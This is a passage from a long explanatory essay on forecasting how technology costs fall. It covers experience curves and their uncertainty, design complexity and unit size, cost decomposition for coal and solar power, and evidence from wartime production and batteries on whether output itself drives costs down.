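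Some sector labels are of little use for forecasting. In Farmer and Lafond's full list of 66 technologies, the energy sector includes solar modules, whose cost fell by about 10% a year, petrol, whose cost barely changed, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The similar rates among chemicals may partly reflect one period in the industry's history, because most of the data come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

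Knowing a technology's sector hardly narrows the range of experience exponents. The exponents for the four hardware products run from 0.27 to 0.91, well inside the range of 0.13 to 1.68 for chemicals. Hardware improved faster per year than other sectors largely because its cumulative production grew by 79% to 128% a year. A forecaster who believes that production drives cost therefore needs a reason to expect a new product's output to grow that fast, and can't predict fast progress just because the product is a kind of information technology.

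### Combining a borrowed rate with a short record

A forecaster with a few years of data doesn't have to choose between the product's own record and a borrowed rate. A weighted average of the two is usually better than either:

estimated rate = a × (own average) + (1 − a) × (average of other technologies)

a = S² / (S² + K²/n)

Here, a is the weight on the new technology's own record, S is the standard deviation of yearly rates across technologies, K is the new technology's volatility, and n is the number of yearly changes in its record.

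The formula follows from comparing two sources of error. The average of the product's own n changes differs from its true rate by a random amount with variance K²/n. The average rate of other technologies differs from that true rate by an amount with variance S², because the new product may progress faster or slower than average. If the two errors are independent, the weighted average has error variance a²K²/n + (1 − a)²S², and the formula gives the value of a that minimizes it.

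The table uses the illustrative values S = 0.115, from all 51 products, and K = 0.15, about solar's volatility. It shows the weight on a technology's own record and the factor by which a ten-year forecast is typically too high or too low. These errors come from the random-walk error formula and include future shocks, which no estimate of the rate can remove.

| Yearly changes observed | Weight on own record | Error with own record only | Error with both |
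|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Borrowing a rate helps a lot in the first two years and very little after ten. The borrowed rate and the product's own data get equal weight when n, the number of years of data, equals K²/S², which is 1.7 in this example. An average rate from a mixed set of technologies is therefore worth slightly less than two years of the product's own data.

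A borrowed rate is worth more when it comes from a better reference class. Suppose the forecaster is sure that the new product belongs with the 47 slower ones, so that S is 0.029, and that its volatility is 0.066, the median in the data. Then K²/S² is about 5, so the borrowed rate is worth about five years of data. The four hardware products give a similar figure because their spread and volatility are both larger. However, four products are too few to measure a spread reliably.

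These calculations ignore the carry-over of shocks from one year to the next, and that carry-over makes a short record less informative. With Farmer and Lafond's preferred value for it, the weight on a technology's own record falls from 0.54 to about 0.45 after two changes, and from 0.75 to about 0.63 after five.

When a technology has no record of its own, its forecast depends entirely on the borrowed rate. This is true of fusion power, since nobody has yet built a commercial plant. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) adds experience curves to a method for estimating what such plants would cost, and applies them to magnets and lasers. The method can lower the projected cost of later plants by a fixed percentage per doubling, and it can treat the learning rate as one of the uncertain inputs in a probabilistic estimate. The probabilistic version is more appropriate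 for a borrowed rate. The method applies learning only to parts that manufacturers would make repeatedly, such as magnet modules, and not automatically to the whole plant.

### Why the skewed spread weakens the formula

The weighting formula works best when rates follow a bell curve, and these rates don't. The average yearly rate is 0.094, but four very fast products pull it up, so 39 of the 51 products are below it. The standard deviation of 0.115 is too wide for the slow group and doesn't describe the fast group.

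The effect on a forecast can be large. If a new product's cost falls at an average log rate of 0.20 over its first two yearly changes, and K is 0.15, the formula gives 0.54 × 0.20 + 0.46 × 0.094, or about 0.15. But no product in the data has a rate near 0.15, so the new product is more likely a slow one that had two good years or a fast one that had two poor years.

A forecaster can account for this by treating the slow and fast groups as separate possibilities. If 4 products in 51 are fast, and volatility is the same in both groups, the chance that the new product is in the fast group after its two good years is only about 4%. The estimated rate is then about 0.08, roughly half what the simple formula gave. Over ten years, the simple formula predicts that the cost will fall to 22% of its starting level, while the two-group version predicts about 45%.

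The two-group answer depends heavily on the assumed share of fast products. A forecaster with good reason to think that the new product resembles computer memory would start with a much higher chance than 4 in 51 that it is fast, and so would forecast much faster progress. That reason has to come from outside the price record, because two or even five noisy years aren't enough to tell which group a product belongs to. Fast technologies also tend to be more volatile, so their early records are the hardest to interpret.

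### Which technologies get into the data

The starting share of fast products, the average and the spread all depend on how the researchers built the collection. Nagy and colleagues searched research articles, government reports and market research, but their ten-year minimum excluded any product that its makers abandoned sooner. Analysts also have more reason to publish an experience curve for a product that got cheaper than for one that didn't. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that using a database of published experience curves limits how far their results apply elsewhere.

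Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, nuclear electricity, petrol, maize, cane sugar and gas cookers. The average log rate of improvement was about 0.005 a year for these 13 and 0.11 for the 53 that remained.

Some of the 13 probably did improve. The cost of Brazilian ethanol fell about 5% a year over 25 years, but it varied so much that the trend failed the test. Combined-cycle gas plants also failed the test because their cost fell 4% a year over only ten years. The test removes technologies with noisy or short records along with stagnant ones.

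Restoring the 13 excluded products lowers the median log rate only slightly, from about 0.07 to 0.06. Among products other than information hardware and DNA sequencing, it raises the standard deviation from about 0.03 to 0.04, mostly because of nuclear electricity. For a product of median volatility, that wider spread cuts the value of a borrowed rate from about five years of data to fewer than three. The 13 are about one in five of the 66 products, which gives a rough estimate of the chance of disappointment. That estimate is probably too low, because products that failed within ten years never entered the collection.

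## Why rates differ: the design of a product and its slowest parts

A forecaster can't tell from a few noisy years of prices whether a new product belongs with technologies that improve slowly or quickly, but its design may help. Engineers know a machine's size and how its parts depend on each other well before it has a price history. If these traits affect how fast its cost falls, a forecaster could choose a reference class by design instead of by sector.

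### Improvement by trial and error

McNerney and colleagues built a simple model that connects a product's design to its experience exponent. The product consists of parts (or, for a production process, steps), and its cost is the sum of theirs. Changing one part can force changes in others. Each attempt at improvement goes as follows:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the parts that depend on it. Counting the chosen part, there are d of them.
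3. Draw a new cost at random for each of these d parts.
4. Keep the change if the new costs add up to less than the old ones, and discard it otherwise.

For a step such as moving a box across a room, a new draw might mean replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt.

Suppose a product has a single part, and its possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a random new design beats it with probability c, and a successful design halves the cost on average. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. After t attempts, the average cost of the best design so far is 1/(1 + t), which is a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99.

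Progress is slower when parts depend on each other, because a change succeeds only if it lowers their combined cost. With three linked parts, halving that cost cuts the chance that the next change succeeds to an eighth of what it was (½ × ½ × ½).

The model also has a number, γ, for how rare cheap designs are. If γ is 1, one random design in ten costs less than a tenth of the maximum. If γ is 2, only one in a hundred does. In general, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd), and the average saving from a success is proportional to c. Multiplying the two gives the speed at which cost falls:

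dc/dt = −B × c^(γd + 1), so in the long run c is proportional to t^(−1/(γd))

Here B is a constant. This is Wright's law with attempts in place of cumulative production, and the experience exponent is

w = 1/(γ × d*)

where d* is the design complexity. If every part affects the same number of parts, d* is just d.

If γd* is 1, the exponent is 1 and cost halves with each doubling of attempts. If γd* is 3, the exponent is 1/3 and cost falls by about 20% per doubling, which is the typical published learning rate. At that rate, halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts.

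Having more parts lengthens the slow stretch at the start but doesn't affect the exponent. In this model, a product with thousands of nearly independent parts improves faster in the long run than one with ten parts that all affect each other.

Measured exponents can also be used to check the model, since γd* in the formula is the number of doublings that halves the cost. It is 1.1 for hard disk drives, 2.6 for solar modules and 14 for wind turbines. If γ were 1 for all three, the slowest part of a wind turbine could improve only through changes that involved 14 parts at once, compared with about one for a hard disk. That is hard to believe, so either γ differs a lot between products or something other than design kept turbine prices up.

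### How one part sets the pace

In real products, some parts affect many others and some affect none. Engineers can make a part cheaper by redesigning it or by redesigning another part that affects it. The easiest route is the one that changes the fewest parts at once, and it determines how fast the part improves in the long run. The number of parts this route changes can differ from one part to another, and the design complexity, d*, is the largest of these numbers.

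Suppose that redesigning a pump's housing also changes the motor mount, the seals and the pipes, so each attempt to improve the housing involves four parts. Each of the other parts can be improved on its own, without changing the housing. With γ at 1, the other parts get 50% cheaper per doubling and soon cost almost nothing, while the housing gets only 16% cheaper. Eventually the housing accounts for nearly the whole cost of the pump, so the pump improves at the housing's rate.

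A highly connected part doesn't always slow a product's improvement. If the pump also has a bracket, and redesigning it changes only the bracket and the housing, the housing can improve through these two-part changes, and the long-run rate rises to 29% per doubling. McNerney and colleagues suggest that designers could speed up progress by reducing the connections between parts.

The number of slow parts also affects how smoothly cost falls. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-part designs 50,000 times each. Where four parts tied for slowest, cost fell fairly steadily, because a lucky improvement in one part made little difference to the total. Where a single part was much slower than the rest, cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. The early record of such a product can be misleading because it may cover only a flat period or come from a time when the faster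 parts still made up most of the cost.

The model assumes that attempts are random, but engineers learn from earlier ones. It also assumes that the pattern of connections never changes, but engineers often improve a product by rearranging it. Finally, it counts attempts, which nobody records. Cumulative production is the usual substitute, but McNerney and colleagues note that investment, research spending or time might be a better one.

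### Tests of the model

Engineers record the connections between parts in a grid called a design structure matrix, with a mark wherever a change in one part affects another. McNerney and colleagues proposed calculating d* from the matrices of many products and comparing it with the products' measured exponents. They didn't run the test, which would be difficult because nobody has a good way to measure γ separately, and because d* depends on whether the matrix lists whole systems, such as a car's electrical system, or individual components.

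In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) considered using design matrices but could find only one for a technology with a measured improvement rate. Making a new matrix means interviewing many engineers, which may be impossible for products from decades ago. They instead used patents, in which inventors usually describe the problems with earlier designs.

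Basnet and an intern read 60 patents and looked for words that signalled one part or function interfering with another. They chose six word roots, including "prevent", "undesir-" and "overcom-". They dropped "problem" because inventors often use it for any chance to improve a product. Then they counted the six roots in about 100 highly cited patents for each of 27 technologies. Aircraft and electric power transmission had some of the highest counts per 100,000 words, and CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest.

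Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the yearly improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random subsets of 14 technologies. This supports the idea that interactions slow progress, but the measure is indirect. Patent-writing habits may differ between industries, and the method did not work for genome sequencing, whose patents are full of chemical formulas. The study also tested yearly improvement in performance, whereas the model predicts an experience exponent.

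With a correlation of 0.56, word count accounts for about 31% of the variance in rates, so knowing a technology's word count narrows the range of its likely rates by only about 17%. If it narrowed the range as much in the cost data, an average rate from a mixed set of technologies would be as informative as about 2.5 years of a product's own data, instead of 1.7.

### Why chips improve faster than engines

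The physics of a product may determine how much its parts interact. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that carry a lot of power, such as engines. A chip processes information using very little power, and its designers can electrically isolate its parts from each other. In an efficient power system, each part must match the next, so changing one affects its neighbours. High power also causes side effects such as heat and vibration, and limits on weight and size push designers to make one part do several jobs.

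Physics also determines how much performance a given change in size will bring. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, combined this effect with interactions in one formula:

yearly improvement rate = g × A/d

Here g is the rate at which useful ideas accumulate across all of science and technology, and d is the number of parts a change typically affects. A is the scaling exponent, so a 1% change in a key dimension improves performance by about A percent.

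A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume and its cost grows roughly with its surface area, so capacity per dollar grows in proportion to the furnace's width, and A is 1. The measured increase in cost when capacity doubles is about 60%, close to the 59% predicted from the geometry. A combustion engine also gains power per unit of volume as it gets bigger, but at most in proportion to its size.

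For chips, the key dimension is the size of a transistor's features. Shrinking the features by 10% lets the chip run about 11% faster and fit about 23% more transistors into the same area. Together these give about 37% more computation, so A is 3. Chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Scaling could explain a factor of three, and fewer interactions would have to explain the rest.

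Basnet and Magee acknowledge that two technologies are too few for a rigorous test, which would need reliable scaling exponents for at least ten. The model can produce roughly the range of measured rates, from 3% to 65% a year, if d varies from 1 to 6 and A from 1 to 4. But they chose 6 as a reasonable maximum for d without measuring it, so the match isn't strong evidence.

The formula also assumes that ideas are equally available to every technology, no matter how much its makers produce or spend on research. If that is wrong, two products with the same physics could improve at very different rates.

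### Small, mass-produced products

Unit size is much easier to measure than design complexity. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, collected published learning rates for 41 technologies, from home appliances to power plants. The rates ranged from −2% for pumped hydroelectric storage to 39% for central air conditioners. On average, the learning rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for each tenfold decrease in unit size. The fitted rate was above 17% for units under 10 kilowatts and below 11% for those over 100 megawatts.

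Small products may improve faster partly because their makers build many more of them, which gives the makers more chances to try a new design and means they lose less if it fails. Small products also wear out sooner, so customers buy new versions more often.

A six-point difference in learning rate has a large effect over many doublings. When a technology grows from one megawatt of total capacity to a million, about 20 doublings, the final unit costs about a quarter as much at a learning rate of 17% as it would at 11%.

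However, unit size explained only 22% of the variance in learning rates. Among technologies of the same size, rates vary about 88% as much as they do across all 41. Sweerts and colleagues also caution about their own result that the original studies calculated learning rates in different ways and that the technologies were at different stages of maturity. Household and transport products were the smallest and learned fastest, averaging 20% compared with 10% for energy supply, so some difference other than size could explain the gap. Even so, the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, used the data in a chart titled *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, whose caption states without qualification that small technologies learn better than large ones.

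Learning rates for energy technologies are usually based on total capacity, not the number of units. If wind turbines double in size, capacity doubles without anyone building more turbines, and any saving from the larger size looks like learning. Healey found that removing the effect of unit size substantially lowered the learning rates of several energy supply technologies.

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) found in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* that unit size explained 33% of the variance in ordinary learning rates. It explained the same share when they removed savings from larger units and counted the number of units built, so the link doesn't depend on how researchers measure experience. In the same study, products that cost more per unit also had many more parts, which makes it hard to tell whether learning rates are higher because products are small or because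 they are simple.

Offshore wind is an exception to the rule that small is better. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, found that a single experience curve gives offshore wind a slightly negative learning rate. When they separated the effect of building more units from the effect of building bigger ones, costs rose with the number of units but fell substantially with their size. They note that costs also depend on water depth and distance from shore, which vary between projects.

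Savings from size can be as large as savings from repetition. A spherical tank that holds twice as much needs only 59% more material, so its cost per litre falls by 21%. But a product can't keep getting bigger, and making it bigger too quickly can raise its cost. Pratama and colleagues conclude that an ordinary experience curve underestimates progress while a technology is growing in size and overestimates it as the technology nears its maximum size. A learning rate from a period of rapid growth in size is therefore a poor guide for a product whose size has settled.

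### Customisation

Some products have to be adapted to each site or customer, so makers can't repeat exactly what they did last time. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) compared 12 low-carbon technologies in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* and argued that design complexity and the need for customisation explain why their costs fell at different rates. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, very complex technologies are hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, so they take a long time to improve. Biomass power, which burns organic waste, has remained expensive.

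Malhotra and Schmidt also warn that complex or customised technologies may have lower learning rates worldwide than in their first local markets. An early record from one country would then be unreliable even for forecasting the same technology elsewhere. Researchers measure complexity and customisation in several ways but have not agreed on one, and Malhotra and Schmidt call for systematic, repeatable methods. Without them, two forecasters could reasonably disagree about how complex or customised a new product is. Twelve cases are also too few to show how much that judgement should change the forecast.

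### Adding up parts that improve at different rates

A forecaster who can't find a good rate for a whole product may be able to find one for each of its main parts. The forecaster then has to project each part's cost separately and add up the results, because the parts' average rate changes over time.

Suppose a product costs $100. Parts that cost $30 get 35% cheaper each year, and parts that cost $70 get 3% cheaper. In the first year the total falls by 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 3%, or 12.6%. At that constant rate, the product would cost $26 after ten years. In fact it would cost $52:

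30 × 0.65^10 + 70 × 0.97^10 = 0.40 + 51.62 = 52.02

| Year | Actual cost | Fast parts' share of cost | Fall over the next year | Cost if the first year's rate continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 30% | 12.6% | $100 |
| 1 | $87 | 22% | 10.1% | $87 |
| 2 | $79 | 16% | 8.2% | $76 |
| 5 | $64 | 5% | 4.8% | $51 |
| 10 | $52 | 0.8% | 3.2% | $26 |
| 20 | $38 | 0.01% | 3.0% | $7 |

The fast parts soon cost so little that further progress in them hardly matters.

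A forecaster couldn't spot the problem in time from the product's own record. Over the first five years, the cost falls by an average of 8.7% a year. Extending that average for another ten years would give a forecast of $26 in year 15, when the real figure would be $44. This kind of slowing might be one reason costs in Farmer and Lafond's tests tended to fall more slowly than forecast beyond about 11 years.

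The same reasoning applies to experience curves. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021) describes how to add up the costs of parts that each have their own learning rate and cumulative production. It cites a study of electrolysers in which metal plates, with an 18% learning rate, made up 51% of a cell's initial cost but only 24% after producers had made 1,000 times as many cells.

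These figures imply that the rest of the cell got about 8% cheaper per doubling, and that the whole cell ended up at about 29% of its original cost. Using the opening average would have given 25%, which is close because the parts' rates are fairly similar. The error would be large if one part improved as fast as computer hardware and another hardly improved.

Counting each part's production separately matters when a new product uses old parts. If a new machine uses a standard electric motor, its makers might double the number of machines ever made each year while barely adding to the number of motors ever made. The motor would then get cheaper much more slowly than the parts that only the new machine uses, even if all the parts had the same learning rate.

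### Coal-fired electricity

Raw materials are often the slowest part of a product to improve. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) calculates the cost of generating electricity from coal in the United States from 1882 to 2006 by adding the costs of fuel, building the plant, and operation and maintenance. The fuel cost depends on the price of coal and how efficiently the plant burns it. The plant's cost per unit of electricity depends on how much it cost to build, the interest rate and how much of the time it runs.

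The table shows how much each factor changed the cost of a kilowatt-hour, in cents at 2006 prices.

| Factor | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the plant | −15.0 | +0.0 |
| Share of the time the plant runs | −7.0 | −0.1 |
| Construction cost | −3.4 | +1.5 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| Price of coal | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Transport, coal quality and interest | +0.5 | +0.2 |
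| Total | −27.2 | +1.8 |

The total cost fell by 90% in the first period and rose by 57% in the second. The fall averaged about 3.3% a year over 68 years. A forecaster in 1970 who extended that rate to 2006 would have predicted a cost of about 0.9 cents, but the actual cost was about 4.9 cents.

Coal power had progressed mainly by becoming more efficient, but average efficiency stopped rising around 1960, at 32–34%. The earliest plants had turned less than 3% of coal's energy into electricity. Typical designs can't exceed about 46% even in theory, so the industry can't repeat that tenfold gain. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%.

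Construction costs rose after 1970 partly because new laws required plants to control pollution. The equipment cost money and made plants more complicated and slower to build. McNerney and colleagues compare this to the Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well for the two decades Ford made the same basic car, but not after Ford moved on to better models. A past rate of progress is a weak guide to future progress once a product has to meet new requirements.

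McNerney and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend in coal's price to trading. If people could predict that coal would become much cheaper or more expensive, speculators would act on the prediction and remove the trend. By 2006, fuel and plant costs each made up a little under half of the total cost of coal-fired electricity. So even if plants became free to build, the electricity would still cost about half as much as before, and its price would rise and fall with the price of coal.

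Researchers can easily overstate the effect of size on costs. Wilson and colleagues cite the coal study for the claim that larger plants explain almost three quarters of the fall in coal power costs from 1908 to 1970. But the study estimates that larger units alone would have cut construction costs to 59% of their 1908 level, while actual construction costs fell to 21%. On a logarithmic scale, size accounts for about a third of that fall, and construction was a small part of the fall in the cost of electricity.

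### Solar modules and the rest of the installation

The cost of solar modules has fallen faster than the other costs of a solar installation, such as mounting equipment, wiring, labour and permits. Modules are small, standard and mass-produced, while each installation has to suit a particular roof or field. As modules get cheaper, the other costs make up a larger share of the total.

Suppose these other costs stay at $0.90 per watt. At the 2013 module price of $0.82 per watt, the whole installation costs $1.72. If the module's price then falls to $0.10, close to recent prices, the installation costs $1.00, or 42% less. If the module then gets 11% cheaper every year for ten years, the installation still costs $0.93. Applying the module's rate to the whole installation would give a forecast of about $0.30.

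A simple sum can also be too pessimistic, because improving one part may reduce how much of another the product needs. If modules convert 25% of sunlight into electricity instead of 20%, the same output takes a fifth less area. If $0.60 per watt of the other costs is proportional to area, those costs would fall by $0.12 per watt, which is more than the $0.10 saved by getting the module for free.

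## Whether making more of a product is what makes it cheaper

In McNerney and colleagues' model, cost falls because engineers keep trying new designs, and cumulative production is only a proxy for the number of attempts. A forecast that a boom in robot production will make robots cheap assumes that the extra production causes the extra fall in cost. A past experience curve can't establish that. Producers may learn from making more, but cost may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as better materials from another industry. Lower prices also attract buyers, so some of the growth in output may be a result of the falling cost.

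### What a fitted experience curve mixes together

In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus argued that an ordinary experience curve can't separate these effects. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his model with two equations:

C = C₀ × Z^(−w) × e^(−at)

Q = Q₀ × C^(−ε) × e^(dt)

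The first equation gives unit cost, where w is the true experience exponent and a is the yearly rate at which cost would fall if production had no effect on it. The second gives yearly output, Q, assuming that price equals cost and producers make whatever buyers want. When the price falls by 1%, sales rise by about ε percent, and d is how fast sales would grow at a constant price.

If output grows steadily, cumulative production grows at the same rate, g. Cost then falls by a + wg a year, and by Sahal's identity the fitted exponent is that fall divided by g:

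fitted exponent = w + a/g

The curve gives the true exponent only if a is zero.

Suppose that, in log units, cost falls by 0.03 a year regardless of production, the true exponent on cumulative production is 0.1, and cumulative production grows by 0.10 a year. Cost then falls by 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.04 a year. A plot of log cost against log cumulative production is a straight line, and the fitted exponent is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. The fit implies that each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 24%, when it really cuts cost by only 7%.

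Suppose production speeds up, so that cumulative production multiplies by 2.7 every year, a rise of 1.0 in natural log terms. The fitted curve predicts that log cost will fall by 0.40 a year, or 33%. It actually falls by 0.03 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.13 a year, or 12%. After five years, a product that started at $20,000 would cost about $10,400, but the curve would predict about $2,700.

In general, if growth changes from g to G, the curve overstates the yearly fall by a × (G/g − 1). The error is zero when G equals g, however wrong the exponent is, so hindcasts over a period of steady growth can't reveal the problem. If growth slows, the curve understates the fall.

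Demand can produce a convincing curve even when producers learn nothing. Suppose w is zero, so extra production does not lower cost, but cost falls by 0.03 a year for other reasons and sales rise by 2% for every 1% fall in price. With no other source of growth, output grows by 0.06 a year and the fitted exponent is 0.5. That is a 29% fall in cost per doubling, larger than the typical published figure of 20%.

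The a/g term may also explain why slow-growing products such as milk have enormous exponents, since dividing even a small unaided improvement by a very low growth rate gives a large number.

### Why a time trend rarely solves the problem

A regression can estimate both effects at once if it includes a time trend. But time and cumulative production usually rise together, as they did in the hindcasts where Nordhaus's formula overfitted, so the estimates are very uncertain and sensitive to small changes in method.

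Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe several examples. In Nordhaus's data, adding a time trend changed some exponents by more than a factor of ten. When Papineau added a time trend to the curves for renewable energy technologies, the effect of experience dropped sharply. Levitt, List and Syverson studied defects in a car assembly plant and found that time and experience had opposite signs in weekly data, but not in a larger set of daily data. Thompson simulated products whose cost depended only on time and persistent random shocks, with sales that rose as prices fell. Regressions on the simulated data still showed an effect of experience.

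A better test needs output that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost.

### American weapons in the Second World War

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a case in US military production. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of price. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price had been one of 12 criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but the three criteria of March 1942 left it out and put speed of delivery first.

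Orders also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not grow exponentially. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and was making 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 and never returned to its peak, but the labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. This suggests that total experience mattered more than current output.

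They assembled three sets of data. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, 124 of them for aircraft, five for ships and 23 from Ford's archives. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products of all kinds. They built it by matching a public record of munitions output with a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has indices of the contract prices that branches of the War Department paid from January 1942 to August 1945.

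For each set, they related changes in log cost to changes in log cumulative production, plus a time trend shared by every product. The table gives the results, with monthly rates in log units.

| Data | Fall in cost per month | Growth of cumulative production per month | Exponent without a time trend | Exponent with a time trend | Time trend's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.066 | 0.201 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 33% |
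| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and the time trend contributed in "roughly similar" proportions to the fall in costs. Monthly output had almost no effect after accounting for experience and time.

Extra production lowered costs, but by much less than an ordinary experience curve would suggest. Adding a time trend cut the curve's exponent by more than 40% in the two datasets on cost and price.

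The equal split also depends on how fast production was growing. Cumulative production of the 523 products grew by nearly 0.9 a year, far faster than that of most peacetime products. If it had grown by 0.10 a year, with the same exponent and time trend, experience would have caused only about a tenth of the fall in cost.

### Limits of the wartime evidence

The contract-price result is the weakest. When the researchers let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out the original value. They had also left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing at rising prices. The labour-hours result passed the same check, but those data mostly cover aircraft, and new machinery can cut labour hours much more than it cuts total cost.

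The split also depends on how much producers had made before the war, which the researchers had to estimate. For aircraft, they assumed that prewar production was a fifth of wartime production, because the US had made about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it. Changing such assumptions often increased the time trend's share, but only implausible assumptions could raise it above about 70%.

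"Experience" in the study also includes anything else that grew along with production of a product. The researchers had no monthly figures for research spending, so they can't separate what producers learned on the job from what came from research. The time trend may also include gains that the war effort produced across many industries. They added total war spending to the regressions, but its effects were inconsistent and rarely significant.

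Wartime factories differed from peacetime ones in ways that could push the result in either direction. The government usually based the final price on a firm's actual costs and allowed a profit of 5% to 13%, so firms had less reason to economise. But the factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, which may be easier to make cheaper than products whose designs keep changing. Exponents also varied widely between products, so the averages predict any one product's exponent poorly.

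### Shipyards, machines and forgetting

In studies of single factories and shipyards, better data can greatly change the explanation for productivity gains. American shipyards built more than 2,400 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, between late 1941 and the end of 1944, and the labour hours per ship fell greatly. In 1965 Rapping attributed this to learning by workers and organisations. Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that most of the gain in labour productivity came from investment in that equipment.

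Demand may still have had an effect, since yards with large orders had good reason to install more equipment. But a forecaster who applies the Liberty ships' learning rate to a new product has to assume that its makers can replace as much labour with machines, and the rate doesn't measure what the machines cost.

Management mattered too. Searle found in 1945 that the rate of improvement differed more between shipyards than between types of ship built in the same yard. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped rising when production was scaled back, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of the earlier gains. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find this pattern in their wider data.

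Producers may also forget. Workers leave, and skills that a factory no longer uses fade. Researchers represent this by counting only part of the old experience each month:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + this month's output

If a factory keeps 96% of its experience each month (δ = 0.96) and makes 100 units a month, its effective experience levels off at 100/0.04, or 2,500 units. Learning then stops lowering its cost, even though cumulative production keeps rising. In the wartime data, allowing for forgetting gave the time trend a somewhat larger share but barely improved the fit. Forgetting matters little during a boom, when most of a factory's experience is recent, and much more once output levels off.

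### Improvement before anyone sells the product

Some technologies improve during periods with no commercial production. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly during such periods. They traced the gains to research and development that introduced new materials, changed the production process and made features smaller.

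These cases show that learning from sales is not the only source of progress. They don't show how common progress before sales is, because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved. They also don't show how much each source contributes once sales begin. Funk and Magee point out that the same research mechanisms can continue after that, and that someone still needs to measure their share. If they do continue, an experience curve that starts with the first sale will count gains from the laboratory as gains from production.

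In all 28 technologies that Magee and colleagues studied, a straight-line trend over time explained more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance. When they replaced time with patents, as a measure of effort, the fit explained less than half of the variation in nine of the technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee, in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, take this to suggest that long-run progress is independent of effort.

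That conclusion is stronger than the patent data can support. Companies may have raised their research budgets steadily in technologies where patent counts were erratic, and a technology can draw on research done elsewhere. Production can also influence research. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a chemical producer and found that cost followed production most closely for products that had their own research projects on the production process. They argue that such research brings a larger return when a product's output is higher. A boom in production could therefore lower costs by attracting research, even if workers on the line learned little.

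### Electric car batteries

The most recent estimate is for electric-car batteries, whose cost has fallen by more than 90% in a decade. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimated a learning rate of 9.2% after accounting for industry-wide progress, factory size, input costs and experience in assembling the cars. Another version of the paper gives 7.5%.

The ordinary experience curve gives a much higher figure. Battery prices have fallen by an average of 19% per doubling of global production since 1998, according to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades*, which reports on an Our World in Data article. After ten doublings, the cost would be 12% of the original at a learning rate of 19%, 38% at 9.2%, and 46% at 7.5%.

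The figures cover different periods, and the lower ones leave out part of the effect of making more batteries. Higher demand also leads companies to build larger factories, and Barwick and colleagues count the resulting saving separately. A forecaster estimating how a boom would change cost should include that saving, but not the progress that would have happened without the boom.

### Carrying a learning rate into a boom

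Photovoltaics, which have an experience exponent of 0.38, show how much the cause of progress matters when production grows faster than in the past. The table applies solar's record to a new product and shows the share of the starting cost that would remain after five years, depending on how much of solar's progress production caused and how fast the new product's cumulative production grows. It assumes that the new product also gets whatever progress solar made independently of production.

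| Share of solar's progress that production caused | Production multiplies by 1.1 a year | By 1.4 a year (solar's rate) | By 2.7 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 55% | 15% |
| Half | 67% | 55% | 29% |
| None | 55% | 55% | 55% |

All three assumptions predict the same cost at solar's own growth rate, so we can't tell from solar's record which is right. In a boom, the ordinary experience curve predicts about half the cost that the even split does. The wartime and battery estimates both suggest that the even split is closer to the truth, though neither is about solar modules. A forecaster would do better to carry over a smaller exponent and a separate yearly rate than the exponent of 0.38.

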